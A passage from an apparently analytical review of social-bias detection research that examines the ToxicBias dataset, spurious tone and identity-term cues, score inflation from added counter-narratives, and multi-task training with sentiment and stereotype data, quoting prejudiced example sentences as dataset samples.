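More data can help, but only if it includes cases where the simple rule fails. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. They predict that a network will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once it has enough data that the reduction in errors outweighs the added complexity. If all the biased texts were hostile and all the others calm, a rule based on tone would leave no errors, and adding more texts of the same kind would not push a network toward a more complex rule.

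A classifier can also learn a shortcut from a cue that is rare in its training data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes film-review classifiers trained on data in which certain actors' names were correlated with positive or negative reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, putting a name associated with praise into negative reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from about 70% to 33%. At 1%, the classifier relied on the names almost completely. These percentages do not carry over to bias detection, because an actor's name is a much more distinct signal than tone.

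*Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes training on several datasets at once and keeping only the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that this works only if the unwanted correlation varies between the datasets. Dataset builders have mostly searched for openly expressed abuse, so biased texts may be more negative than unbiased ones to a similar degree in every dataset. If so, the method will treat negative tone as a reliable sign of bias.

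### When a correlation counts as spurious

Researchers disagree about which correlations a language classifier should ignore. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021), arguing that no single feature, such as the presence of a word, should predict the label in a test of language understanding, because context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. A dataset with two labels meets their standard if both labels are equally likely given any single feature.

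They also model how a dataset comes to miss that standard. A collector starts with a population in which the feature is uninformative. Whenever the collector draws a text that has the feature but not the label, they reject it with probability r and draw again. Among the texts with the feature, the proportion with the label is then:

P(label | feature) = 1 / (2 − r)

In the first invented training set, 450 of the 650 negative texts are biased, or about 69%. If half of the available negative texts were biased, a collector would get this proportion by rejecting five ninths of the unbiased ones. Collecting more texts in the same way would keep the proportion at about 69%.

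Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats very different correlations alike. In the review "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. For Eisenstein, a correlation is spurious in the causal sense if the feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the correct label. Label counts can show that a feature predicts the label, but judging the second condition requires knowledge of the subject. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) agrees that no statistic computed from a single dataset of labeled texts can show why a feature and a label are correlated.

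The result of Eisenstein's test depends on how social bias is defined. If "bad" is changed to "good" in "All Asian people are bad drivers", the label stays the same under Evans and colleagues' definition, which counts favourable stereotypes as bias, so the negativity is spurious. Sahoo and colleagues label only negative bias, so the same edit changes their label, and an unfavourable view of the group is part of what that label means.

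Few researchers apply a causal test like Eisenstein's. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More common objections were that a correlation would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was not something a person would use (18%). These criteria can conflict. On a forum where nearly all prejudice is hostile, negative tone might keep predicting bias for years, but a rule based on it would flag a harmless sentence such as "Muslims are grieving".

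### Negativity as partial evidence

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing every imperfect cue is a mistake. They note that people rely on what is usually true when they lack context, for example by assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. By the same reasoning, a hostile remark about a group is more likely to express prejudice than a calm one, and a classifier that ignored this would discard real evidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that dataset builders can remove every shortcut. Balancing single words leaves combinations of words that predict the label, and balancing every combination would leave the classifier nothing to learn.

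*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a way to decide how a classifier should use such a feature. A feature's necessity is how likely the label is to change when the feature is replaced, and its sufficiency is how likely adding the feature to a text is to produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the words around it.

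Negative tone has low sufficiency for social bias, because most complaints and expressions of grief involve no prejudice. Whether it is necessary depends on how the label defines bias. If the label covers only negative bias, removing the unfavourable claim from the sentence about Asian drivers also removes the bias. A detector for that label should therefore respond to negative tone, but only together with whom the text describes and what it claims about them.

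*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested a related cue, profanity. In the tweets that Founta and colleagues collected, the presence of profanity has a correlation of 0.67 with a label that combines "abusive" and "hateful". An ordinary classifier trained on these tweets wrongly flagged about 65% of the harmless test tweets that contained profanity. A training method that discourages reliance on such words reduced these false alarms, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%.

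The lost accuracy is limited evidence for keeping the cue, because the test tweets came from the same collection. Founta and colleagues had deliberately added tweets that were strongly negative and contained offensive words. If this selection strengthened the cue, the cue will look useful in any test on that collection. Researchers would need labelled text from the place where they plan to use the classifier to find out how useful the cue is there.

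Using negativity is justified if the aim is to find hostile bias, if negativity also predicts that bias in the text where the detector will run, and if the detector weighs it alongside other evidence. In the invented new texts, the likelihood ratio for negative tone is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. Alone, a negative tone raises the probability of bias from 5% to about 6%, too little to justify flagging a text. If independent evidence had already put the probability at 45%, a negative tone would raise it to about 51%, which could reasonably move a borderline text up a moderator's reading list. A calm tone would lower the initial 5% only to about 4%, so it is very weak evidence that a text is free of prejudice.

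## What happened when toxic comments were relabelled for social bias

Sahoo and colleagues built ToxicBias by asking new annotators which comments already labelled toxic also expressed social bias. The annotators labelled about 80% of the comments biased. Most of the classifiers trained on this dataset did little better than labelling every comment biased. Scores rose sharply when the researchers added several thousand calm replies to hate speech, but the classifiers may not have become any better at recognising bias.

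### The comments and the identity-attack label

The comments come from Civil Comments, a company that ran comment sections for other websites. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) traces them to English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, although Sahoo and colleagues describe them as Wikipedia comments. The company published its archive when it closed, and Jigsaw recruited people to rate the comments for toxicity and several subtypes. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), about ten people rated each comment, and the score for a label is the fraction who chose it.

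One of the subtypes is "identity attack", which Jigsaw defines as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" (given in Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*). A comment must be negative or hateful to meet this definition, so a patronising compliment would not.

Goyal and colleagues also asked three groups of Americans to rate 25,500 of the comments again. Raters who were neither LGBTQ nor African American had 9.5% lower odds of calling a comment an identity attack than LGBTQ raters, and 5.8% lower odds than African American raters. These differences are small, but they could change the label of a comment near a cut-off.

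### What the annotators decided

Sahoo and colleagues kept only comments with an identity-attack score of at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the raters had seen an attack. This left 5,409 comments, about 0.3% of the archive. Two annotators independently marked each comment as biased or neutral. For biased comments, they also recorded the category of bias, the group targeted and the stereotype implied. For example, they recorded that "I wish gay men would just leave children alone" implies that gay men are paedophiles, although the comment contains no insult.

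The annotators marked 4,325 comments as biased and 1,084 as neutral. Race was the most common category, with 2,202 comments, followed by religion (1,573), LGBTQ people (576), gender (358) and politics (218). Some comments belong to more than one category. Agreement between the annotators, measured on only the first 2,500 comments, was a kappa of 0.643. An expert with a postgraduate degree in sociology settled their disagreements.

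So four out of five identity attacks were also biased by the standard that Sahoo and colleagues used. That is a high proportion, but the two definitions are close to begin with, since both require something unfavourable about people because of their identity. The hard cases show where they come apart:

| Kind of comment | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Trump said "Mexicans are rapists and drug dealers" | Biased, because repeating a prejudice does as much harm |
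| Question | "Why does Netflix hate gay people?" | Neutral |
| Question | "Why are black thugs coming out here murdering locals?" | Biased |
| Sarcasm | "Ah yes, re-education! That's what us nasty white folks need." | Neutral, as self-criticism |
| Sarcasm | A joke that Islamic State loves Westerners so much that it keeps their heads as souvenirs | Biased against Islam |
| Personal attack | "You Johnny are a white hating racist" | Neutral, because Johnny is not a prominent politician |
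| Missing context | "Is that the white kind?" | Neutral, because "white" could mean the colour |

Some of these rulings are debatable. Under the rule on quotations, a comment that repeats Trump's remark to condemn it counts as biased. The joke about Islamic State attacks a terrorist organisation, and another annotator might not have extended it to Muslims in general. Sahoo and colleagues also mention a comment containing a racial slur that they would consider harmless from a Black writer and offensive from anyone else, but the annotators could not see who had written it.

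Their background may also have affected the labels. Both were Asian men aged 23 to 26, and the comments they judged mostly concern Western societies. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the labels may not suit other cultures. A later dataset, *On the Development of ToxicBias-Reasoning for Responsible Multicultural Bias Detection and Explanation*, adds examples of Indian prejudices, including 247 about caste. Most of its 7,562 statements are still biased, at about 75%.

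Sahoo and colleagues labelled only negative bias and left favourable bias for future work. Few flattering stereotypes could have passed the identity-attack filter, and the annotators would not have marked the rest as biased, so no classifier could learn from these labels that praise can be prejudiced. However, negative tone alone should do little to separate biased comments from neutral ones, because many of the neutral comments are also bitter.

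### How well the classifiers did

The test set contained 519 biased comments and 131 neutral ones, so labelling every comment biased would give an accuracy of 0.80 and a macro-F1 of 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues tested two simple classifiers based on word counts, a small neural network (Bi-LSTM), and two language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, which they trained further on ToxicBias. One version of BERT first predicted whether a comment was biased and then which categories applied. The other, called "multi-task", predicted both at once.

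| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy with replies added | Macro-F1 with replies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | – |
| BERT, multi-task | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| BERT, two-step | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The two simple classifiers learned almost nothing. The support vector machine's scores are exactly what a program would get by labelling every comment biased in a test set where 84% are. The published test set is 80% biased, so Sahoo and colleagues apparently scored some classifiers on different comments. The scores for two-step BERT don't fit the published test set either. Given its reported accuracy and its average recall of 0.66, its average precision on those 650 comments would have to be above 0.8, but the reported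 figure is 0.62. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

GPT-2's scores do fit the published test set, and imply that it identified about 74% of the biased comments and correctly labelled about 58% of the neutral ones. This is better than guessing, but would be a poor basis for moderating a forum. Larger models have not done much better on the same task. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8b and 0.60 for Gemma-7b when trained on ToxicBias.

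Distinguishing prejudice from other hostility may be hard in this dataset. The classifiers had only 867 neutral comments to learn from, and many labels depended on subtle judgments like those about Johnny and Islamic State.

Predicting the category was easier, with multi-task BERT reaching a macro-F1 of 0.92 for religion and 0.86 for both race and LGBTQ people. A classifier can often identify the category from the group a comment mentions, without interpreting what the comment says about that group.

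### Harmless sentences flagged as biased

Sahoo and colleagues list several harmless sentences that multi-task BERT labelled as biased. It put "Quran is a holy book" under religion, "Do they come in men's sizes?" under gender, and a remark about black holes under race. Sahoo and colleagues attribute these errors to identity terms. The categories support this explanation, since the word "black" seems to have been enough to trigger the race label in a sentence about astronomy. Negative tone can't explain the errors, because none of the three sentences is negative.

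The evidence is weaker for the decision that the sentences were biased at all. Multi-task BERT flagged nearly every test comment. Its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all fit a classifier that recognised about 6 of the 131 neutral comments and called the other 644 comments biased. It might also have flagged harmless sentences that contain no identity terms, but Sahoo and colleagues report no test on such sentences.

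It is also hard to believe that half of Jigsaw's raters saw an identity attack in "Quran is a holy book". If the sentence came from outside ToxicBias, multi-task BERT was classifying a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the classifier came to associate identity terms with bias because these terms appear more often in biased comments than in neutral ones. That is true as a raw count, but it would be true of most words in a dataset that is 80% biased. What matters is whether comments that name a group are biased more often than the rest. Of the five groups for which they give figures, this holds only for Muslims:

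| Group mentioned | Comments | Share biased |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1,263 | 87% |
| Black people | 1,291 | 80% |
| LGBT people | 778 | 77% |
| Women | 586 | 76% |
| Jewish people | 269 | 74% |

A mention of Muslims multiplies the odds of bias by about 1.7, while a mention of Jewish people multiplies them by about 0.7, so it is slight evidence against bias. Group names are thus a weak cue within ToxicBias. A more obvious problem is that the training data lacks ordinary, harmless text about any group.

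### Adding calm replies to hate speech

Sahoo and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding 7,219 counter-narratives, which are replies that answer hate speech with facts and arguments instead of abuse. These came from two collections, CONAN and Multi-target CONAN, and were labelled neutral.

Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) built the earlier collection, *CONAN*, by asking trainers at three non-governmental organisations to write typical anti-Muslim statements. More than 100 of the organisations' staff and volunteers then wrote replies. Their guidelines were to avoid abuse, use credible evidence, think about their tone and be careful with sarcasm. In one reply to the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist, the writer points out that every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker or doctor, and asks what the point is. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*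 (2026) describes a later collection, expanded from 880 expert-written pairs, that also favours informed, non-aggressive replies.

With the replies added, macro-F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.86 for two-step BERT and from 0.49 to 0.86 for multi-task BERT. "Quran is a holy book" was now classified as neutral, while "Muslims are invaders" was still classified as biased.

Sahoo and colleagues don't say whether they added the replies to the test set as well as the training set, but the scores suggest that they did. On the original 650 test comments, two-step BERT's new accuracy of 0.88 and average recall of 0.86 would imply an average precision of about 0.81, but the reported figure is 0.86. The scores would fit a test set in which roughly a third of the texts are biased. With the replies included, 4,325 of the 12,628 texts (34%) are biased. The scores would also fit a test set that is about two-thirds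 biased, but nothing in the published description would produce one.

If the test set did contain replies, a classifier could have earned a high score just by recognising them. Suppose that a program calls every counter-narrative neutral and every news comment biased. Applied to the whole enlarged collection, it would be right about all 7,219 replies and all 4,325 biased comments, and wrong about all 1,084 neutral comments:

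accuracy = (7,219 + 4,325) / 12,628 ≈ 0.91

The program's macro-F1 would also be about 0.91, higher than any score that Sahoo and colleagues report. On the original comments alone, the same program would label every comment biased and get a macro-F1 of 0.44. The improvement to 0.86 is therefore no evidence that BERT got better at telling biased comments from other hostile ones.

After the addition, replies make up 87% of all neutral texts. Their writers had instructions to stay calm, so calm tone is an obvious way to recognise them. Length, grammar and requests for evidence could also serve as cues. The effect is much like that of the invented developer's decision to replace hostile unbiased comments with calm text, which made tone a useful guide again.

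The replies are harder to recognise because many repeat the prejudice they answer. In one, the writer asks whether the other person is really claiming that every Muslim man in Italy has raped or will rape Italian women, so neither the identity term nor the word "rape" marks the reply as neutral. Some replies are also not especially calm, and Chung and colleagues' annotators could assign "negative tone" as a type. A classifier trained on such text might learn to distinguish writers who endorse a prejudice from those who reject it.

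The labels treat quoted prejudice inconsistently. A news comment that quotes Trump's claim about Mexicans counts as biased whatever its writer thinks of the claim, while a counter-narrative that restates a prejudice counts as neutral. Sahoo and colleagues assumed that the counter-narratives contained no negative bias and did not have annotators check them. As a result, a quotation labelled biased may differ from one labelled neutral only in writing style.

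Duplicate replies may also have inflated the scores. Chung and colleagues had each hateful statement paraphrased twice and paired the paraphrases with the original replies, so a reply can appear three times in CONAN. Unless Sahoo and colleagues removed the duplicates before splitting the data, some test replies could also have appeared word for word in BERT's training data.

### Scores for each group

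Adding the replies also improved the scores for individual groups. Sahoo and colleagues used three measures introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). One of these, subgroup AUC, covers only texts about one group. Before the replies were added, it was 0.48 for texts about Black people and 0.47 for texts about Jewish people, which is no better than guessing, and 0.81 or 0.82 for the other three groups. Afterwards it ranged from 0.86 to 0.96.

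The early figures are uncertain because they depend on very few texts. ToxicBias has about 69 neutral comments that mention Jewish people, so a 12% test set would contain about eight of them. If the neutral texts are mostly replies, the later figures have the same weakness as the macro-F1.

The other two measures compare texts about a group with texts that don't mention it. One falls when neutral texts about the group score higher than biased texts that don't mention it (false alarms), and the other falls when biased texts about the group score lower than neutral texts that don't mention it (missed bias). The table shows both measures after the replies were added, and estimates how the replies changed the share of biased texts. The estimate assumes that each reply mentions the group it defends.

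| Group | Replies added | Share biased, before → after | AUC that drops with false alarms | AUC that drops with missed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 4,996 | 87% → 18% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Jewish people | 593 | 74% → 23% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Women | 661 | 76% → 36% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| LGBT people | 617 | 77% → 43% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 352 | 80% → 63% | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Muslims received by far the most replies, and the classifier now tends to miss bias against them more often than it raises false alarms. Black people received the fewest, and the classifier's main problem with texts about them is still false alarms. Across the three groups in between, the balance also shifts from false alarms towards missed bias as the number of replies rises. This suggests that the classifier still associates a group's name with how often texts about that group are biased. Five groups are too few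 to be sure, but if the pattern is real, the replies partly reversed the association for Muslims instead of removing it.

Sahoo and colleagues give six example sentences to show how the replies affected the classifier. The neutral ones are all calm, such as "Islam is a peaceful religion", and the biased ones are all openly hostile, so a classifier that relied on tone would get all six right. The researchers could have learned more by reporting scores for the 131 original neutral comments separately, or by testing the classifier on polite prejudice such as "You are so smart for a woman".

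### Comments that nobody flagged as attacks

Sahoo and colleagues' annotators labelled 80% of the flagged comments as biased. They never saw the other 99.7% of the archive, so we can't tell from their labels what share of all biased comments had been flagged.

That remainder could contain a lot of prejudice. Borkan and colleagues counted 53,429 comments that mention women, of which 13.68% were toxic and about 46,000 were not. If only 1% of those non-toxic comments expressed prejudice, that would be about 460 comments, slightly more than the 448 or so biased comments in ToxicBias that mention women. The real percentage is unknown.

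The cut-off is also especially likely to exclude subtle prejudice. If three raters out of ten recognise an attack, the comment scores 0.3 and never reaches the annotators. Goyal and colleagues found that such disagreement is more common when a comment concerns identity. When LGBTQ or African American raters differed sharply from other raters on a comment's toxicity, the comment mentioned an identity 71% of the time, compared with about half the time when they agreed. To estimate how often prejudice goes unflagged, annotators would have to read a random sample of comments that mention social groups, including those in which no rater saw an attack.

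## Training experiments that add sentiment or stereotype data

Because classifiers trained on ToxicBias score poorly, researchers have tried training them on a second task at the same time. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya added either a dataset of stereotypes or film reviews labelled for sentiment, and each improved the scores.

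It is surprising that the film reviews helped, since they have nothing to do with prejudice. Tomar and colleagues suggest that because ToxicBias consists largely of hate speech, which is mostly negative, learning about sentiment helped the models associate negativity with bias. If they are right, the experiment shows bias detectors learning tone from hate-speech data. But it can't rule out other explanations for the results.

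### How one model learns two tasks

Researchers call the added task an auxiliary task. Tomar and colleagues used language models with two output layers, or "heads". The body of the model turns a text into a list of numbers, which both heads take as input. One head estimates how likely the text is to be biased. The other predicts whether the text contains a stereotype or, in the film-review version, whether the review is favourable.

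In the ToxicBias experiments, the two tasks use different texts. A news comment trains the bias head and the shared body, while a film review trains the sentiment head and the shared body. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) gives the usual quantity to minimise, a weighted sum of the average errors on each dataset:

total error = w₁ × average error on comments + w₂ × average error on reviews

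The bias head is never trained on sentiment labels, so film reviews can affect it only by changing the body's output. The sentiment head needs that output to represent negativity clearly, and once it does, the bias head can use that information too.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this side effect with artificial data and images in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*. In one test, a network had to identify two handwritten digits side by side, with a head for each. The digits were correlated in the training data, but the correlation changed in the test data. The two-headed network got 84.6% of the test pictures right, compared with 87.4% for networks that learned one digit at a time, although it did slightly better in training. It also relied more on the wrong digit, which accounted for 33% of its sensitivity to the picture, compared with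 26% for the single-digit networks.

Hu and colleagues also proved, for a simple case, that if two labels agree more or less often than chance, the best classifier for one gives some weight to the other's features. So Tomar and colleagues' explanation is possible if bias and negative tone are correlated within ToxicBias.

### Results on ToxicBias

The film reviews came from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and the stereotypes from StereoSet, a collection of crowd-written sentences for testing language models. The table shows the macro-F1 for bias with BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A model that labelled every comment as biased would score 0.44.

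| Model | ToxicBias alone | With film reviews | With stereotypes | Film-review gain as a share of the stereotype gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 45% |
| ALBERT | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.610 | 76% |
| BERT | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 68% |

For RoBERTa, the last column comes from these unrounded scores:

(0.6362 − 0.6224) / (0.6528 − 0.6224) = 0.0138 / 0.0304 ≈ 45%

Tomar and colleagues conclude that the gains from stereotype data come from the close relationship between bias and stereotypes, and not merely from learning two tasks. Their results support a weaker claim, because most of the gain for ALBERT and BERT also appeared when the second task was about films. The relationship with stereotypes can account for the remaining difference of 0.014 to 0.019.

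A few comments could produce a difference of that size, because only 131 of the 650 test comments are neutral. If a classifier labels 100 comments neutral and is right about 45 of them, its macro-F1 is about 0.63. Correctly labelling five more neutral comments raises that to about 0.65. Tomar and colleagues give one score for each model and setup, and report no significance tests for ToxicBias. All three models scored higher with stereotype data than with film reviews, which is some evidence of a real difference, but they were all tested on the same small set of comments.

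Other details of training may matter as much as the second task. BERT's best score here, 0.641, is close to the score Sahoo and colleagues reported for two-step BERT without added data, though they may have used different test comments.

Tomar and colleagues also trained three larger models that generate text. Adding stereotype data raised scores on ToxicBias by 0.031 for Llama, 0.042 for Gemma and 0.068 for Mistral. The researchers did not add film reviews to these models' training data.

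### Whether the models linked negativity with bias

Tone is not a useful sign of bias in ToxicBias, even though hate speech is common there, because many of the neutral comments are hostile too. Among the examples that Tomar and colleagues print, "The shooter must be Muslim" is labeled biased and "you dont like blacks you dont like gays who do you like?" is labeled neutral, though the second sounds at least as hostile. Tomar and colleagues don't report how negative each class is, but scoring the comments with a sentiment word list would give a first estimate.

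The improvement in macro-F1 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT learned to treat all negativity as bias. A model that did so would label almost every comment in ToxicBias biased, and its macro-F1 would fall towards 0.44. BERT's macro-F1 rose from 0.581 to 0.622, so it must have become better at separating biased comments from neutral ones. It might have learned that the most negative comments are more likely to be biased, or it might have combined tone with information about the target. The latter could be a sensible use of sentiment.

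Stereotype data may teach tone as well, which would undermine the comparison between the two added tasks. StereoSet pairs each stereotype with a sentence that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. Pujari, Oveson and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection*, quote an example in which an Arab man "must be a terrorist" in the stereotype and "must be a pacifist" in the contradiction. A model could tell those apart by tone alone. In other examples the contradiction is more negative, as when a stereotype describes Ethiopians as thin and good at distance running and its contradiction calls them fat and unathletic. If the stereotypes are more negative on average, some of the gain from StereoSet may also come from tone.

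The ToxicBias test set also could not show whether a model relied on tone, because it contained few prejudiced texts with a friendly tone and few harmless complaints. A model could have become worse at classifying such texts while its ToxicBias score improved.

### Extra training as an explanation

The second task may have helped simply by giving the models more practice at classifying text. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, found that even a simple task can have this effect. They cut Wikipedia sentences in half and trained RoBERTa to pick the real ending from four options, three of which a language model had written. They then trained it on other tasks, including questions about social situations and inferences from medical notes. Training on sentence endings first improved results on both, although it taught the model nothing specific to either.

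The preliminary task helped partly by reducing the number of training runs that failed badly. It helped most when the main task had few examples, and as few as 2,000 preliminary examples of a similar kind made a noticeable difference. ToxicBias has only 4,327 training comments, so it might also benefit.

However, extra training does not always help. When Chang and Lu used grammar judgments as the preliminary task, RoBERTa's best accuracy on a pronoun test fell by 3.8 percentage points. They trained on the two tasks in sequence rather than together, so their results are only indirect evidence about two-headed models.

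Tomar and colleagues have a result of their own that points to extra training. They combined StereoSet with BABE, a dataset of news sentences that experts had labelled for slanted wording:

| Model | BABE alone | With stereotypes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.857 | 0.868 | +0.011 |
| ALBERT | 0.846 | 0.830 | −0.015 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.832 | +0.011 |
| Llama | 0.739 | 0.842 | +0.103 |
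| Gemma | 0.756 | 0.852 | +0.096 |
| Mistral | 0.737 | 0.841 | +0.104 |

The three larger models gained about 0.10 on BABE, which tests for slanted news, more than they gained on ToxicBias. If stereotype data helped because stereotypes are closely related to social bias, the gains should have been larger on ToxicBias, since slanted news need not mention a social group. The larger models had also started well behind the others on BABE, so they may simply have needed more training. The biggest improvement that Tomar and colleagues highlight, 13.92%, matches Llama's result on BABE, so it is an improvement in detecting slanted news, not prejudice.

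Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, provide a more careful test of auxiliary tasks for news slant. They gathered 59 tasks related to bias in a broad sense, including sentiment, hate speech, stereotypes and fake news. They trained RoBERTa on some or all of these tasks, then on BABE, and averaged the F1 score over 30 runs:

| Tasks before BABE | F1 on BABE |
|---|---|
| None | 80.8 |
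| Ten chosen at random | 81.9 |
| Ten chosen for their similarity to BABE | 82.3 |
| All 59 | 84.1 |

Ten random tasks gave about 70% of the gain from ten carefully chosen ones, and using every task helped far more than choosing carefully. This fits the idea that extra training helps in itself, although even the random tasks came from a bias-related collection. Scores for the same setup varied by roughly a point between runs. On this scale, stereotype data beat film reviews by 1.4 to 1.9 points on ToxicBias, so the difference could easily shrink or grow if Tomar and colleagues repeated the training.

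Horych and colleagues also grouped the tasks into nine families, trained each pair of families together, and measured how each family affected the others. On average, sentiment tasks, which included SST-2, improved performance on other families by 0.11%, and emotion tasks improved it by 0.34%. Hate-speech tasks reduced it by 0.87%, and tasks about group prejudice, which included StereoSet, reduced it by 1.04%. Adding stereotype data is therefore not reliably more helpful than adding sentiment data, although these averages cover many kinds of task and don't show how each family would affect performance on ToxicBias.

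Earlier experiments with abusive language also had mixed results:

- Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, found that learning to recognise emotions improved abuse detection on several datasets.
- *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes a sexism detector that first learned several abusive-language tasks. Learning them together, with descriptions of the labels, improved its results.
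- Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues (2023), in *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, worked on the same sexism data and found that joint training did no better than ordinary training at detecting sexism, although it was better at sorting sexist posts into broad categories.

### Sentences labelled for both bias and stereotypes

Tomar and colleagues also built StereoBias, a dataset of 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and a similar collection called CrowS-Pairs. Every sentence has one label for bias and another for stereotypes, so joint training on StereoBias adds a second label but no new text. This means any improvement can't come from extra text.

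They tried two forms of joint training. One used two heads, as before, and the other used a single head that predicted one of four combinations: neither label, bias only, stereotype only, or both. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement in bias detection over training on bias alone.

| Model | Bias alone | Two heads | Four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.741 | 0.774* | 0.747 |
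| ALBERT | 0.723 | 0.740* | 0.742* |
| BERT | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.752* |
| Llama | 0.730 | 0.743* | 0.749* |
| Gemma | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.750 |
| Mistral | 0.720 | 0.756* | 0.754* |

The average gain was a little under 0.02 with either method. Joint training did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and eight of those improvements were significant. These results are better evidence for the value of stereotype labels than the ToxicBias experiment provides. However, the significance test compared two sets of predictions on the same sentences, so it shows that one trained model did better than another, but not how much the scores would change if the researchers trained both again.

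In the published examples, the joint model both succeeds and fails at detecting prejudice that contains no insult. It recognised "Blacks don't get into nature very much" as biased, which the model trained on bias alone missed. But it missed "Gay men are vain and obsessed with their appearances", which the other model caught. Tomar and colleagues picked these sentences to illustrate each outcome, so the examples can't show whether joint training helps more with hostile or with mild prejudice. StereoBias has no sentiment labels that could be used to check this.

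### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out why film reviews helped, researchers would need a control task that uses the same reviews but doesn't train the model on sentiment. They could adapt Chang and Lu's method by replacing the second half of some reviews with text from a language model and training the classifier to spot the replacements. They would then train models on ToxicBias alone and on ToxicBias plus the control task, sentiment data or stereotype data, adding the same number of examples each time. Running each setup about 30 times, as Horych and colleagues did, would show how much the scores vary by chance.

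The test set should include equal numbers of texts with hostile prejudice, texts with friendly prejudice, complaints without prejudice, and pleasant texts without prejudice, all with similar subjects and lengths. The complaints and the texts with friendly prejudice matter most. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained with sentiment data, compared with one trained on the control task.

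| Why film reviews help | False alarms on complaints | Friendly prejudice missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model links negativity with bias | More | More |
| Any extra training helps | About the same | About the same |
| Knowing about sentiment helps the model interpret a text | Fewer | Fewer |

More than one explanation could be partly right. For example, extra training might account for most of the gain, while sentiment data also pushed the model towards a rule based on tone. Comparing the control task with ToxicBias alone would measure the effect of extra training, and comparing sentiment with the control task would measure the additional effect of sentiment data.

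Tomar and colleagues attribute the gain to the hate speech in ToxicBias, so it should shrink on a less hostile dataset where biased and unbiased texts have a similar tone. Repeating the experiment on such a dataset would be another way to test their explanation. StereoBias is a candidate, but researchers would first have to measure the tone of both classes, because biased examples can contain more negative language even in a dataset without much hate speech.

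As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the film-review comparison, so the only direct evidence is one score for each of three models.

### Combining hate-speech and bias datasets

Evans and colleagues took a simpler approach and pooled several datasets under a single set of labels. Their basic collection had 125,128 tweets, drawn from the datasets of Davidson's team and of Founta and colleagues, and from a dataset about online harassment. They labeled hateful, offensive, abusive and harassing tweets "biased" and the rest "non-biased". This labeling does not match their own definition of bias, which requires a social group.

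A small language model was trained on the basic collection and tested on larger ones. For comparison, a model was also trained on each larger collection. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for biased and non-biased text.

| Test collection | Trained on the basic collection | Trained on the same collection as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| With more tweets about sexism | 0.878 | 0.891 |
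| With StereoSet and two hate-speech datasets covering many groups | 0.784 | 0.860 |
| With all of these and CONAN | 0.765 | 0.852 |

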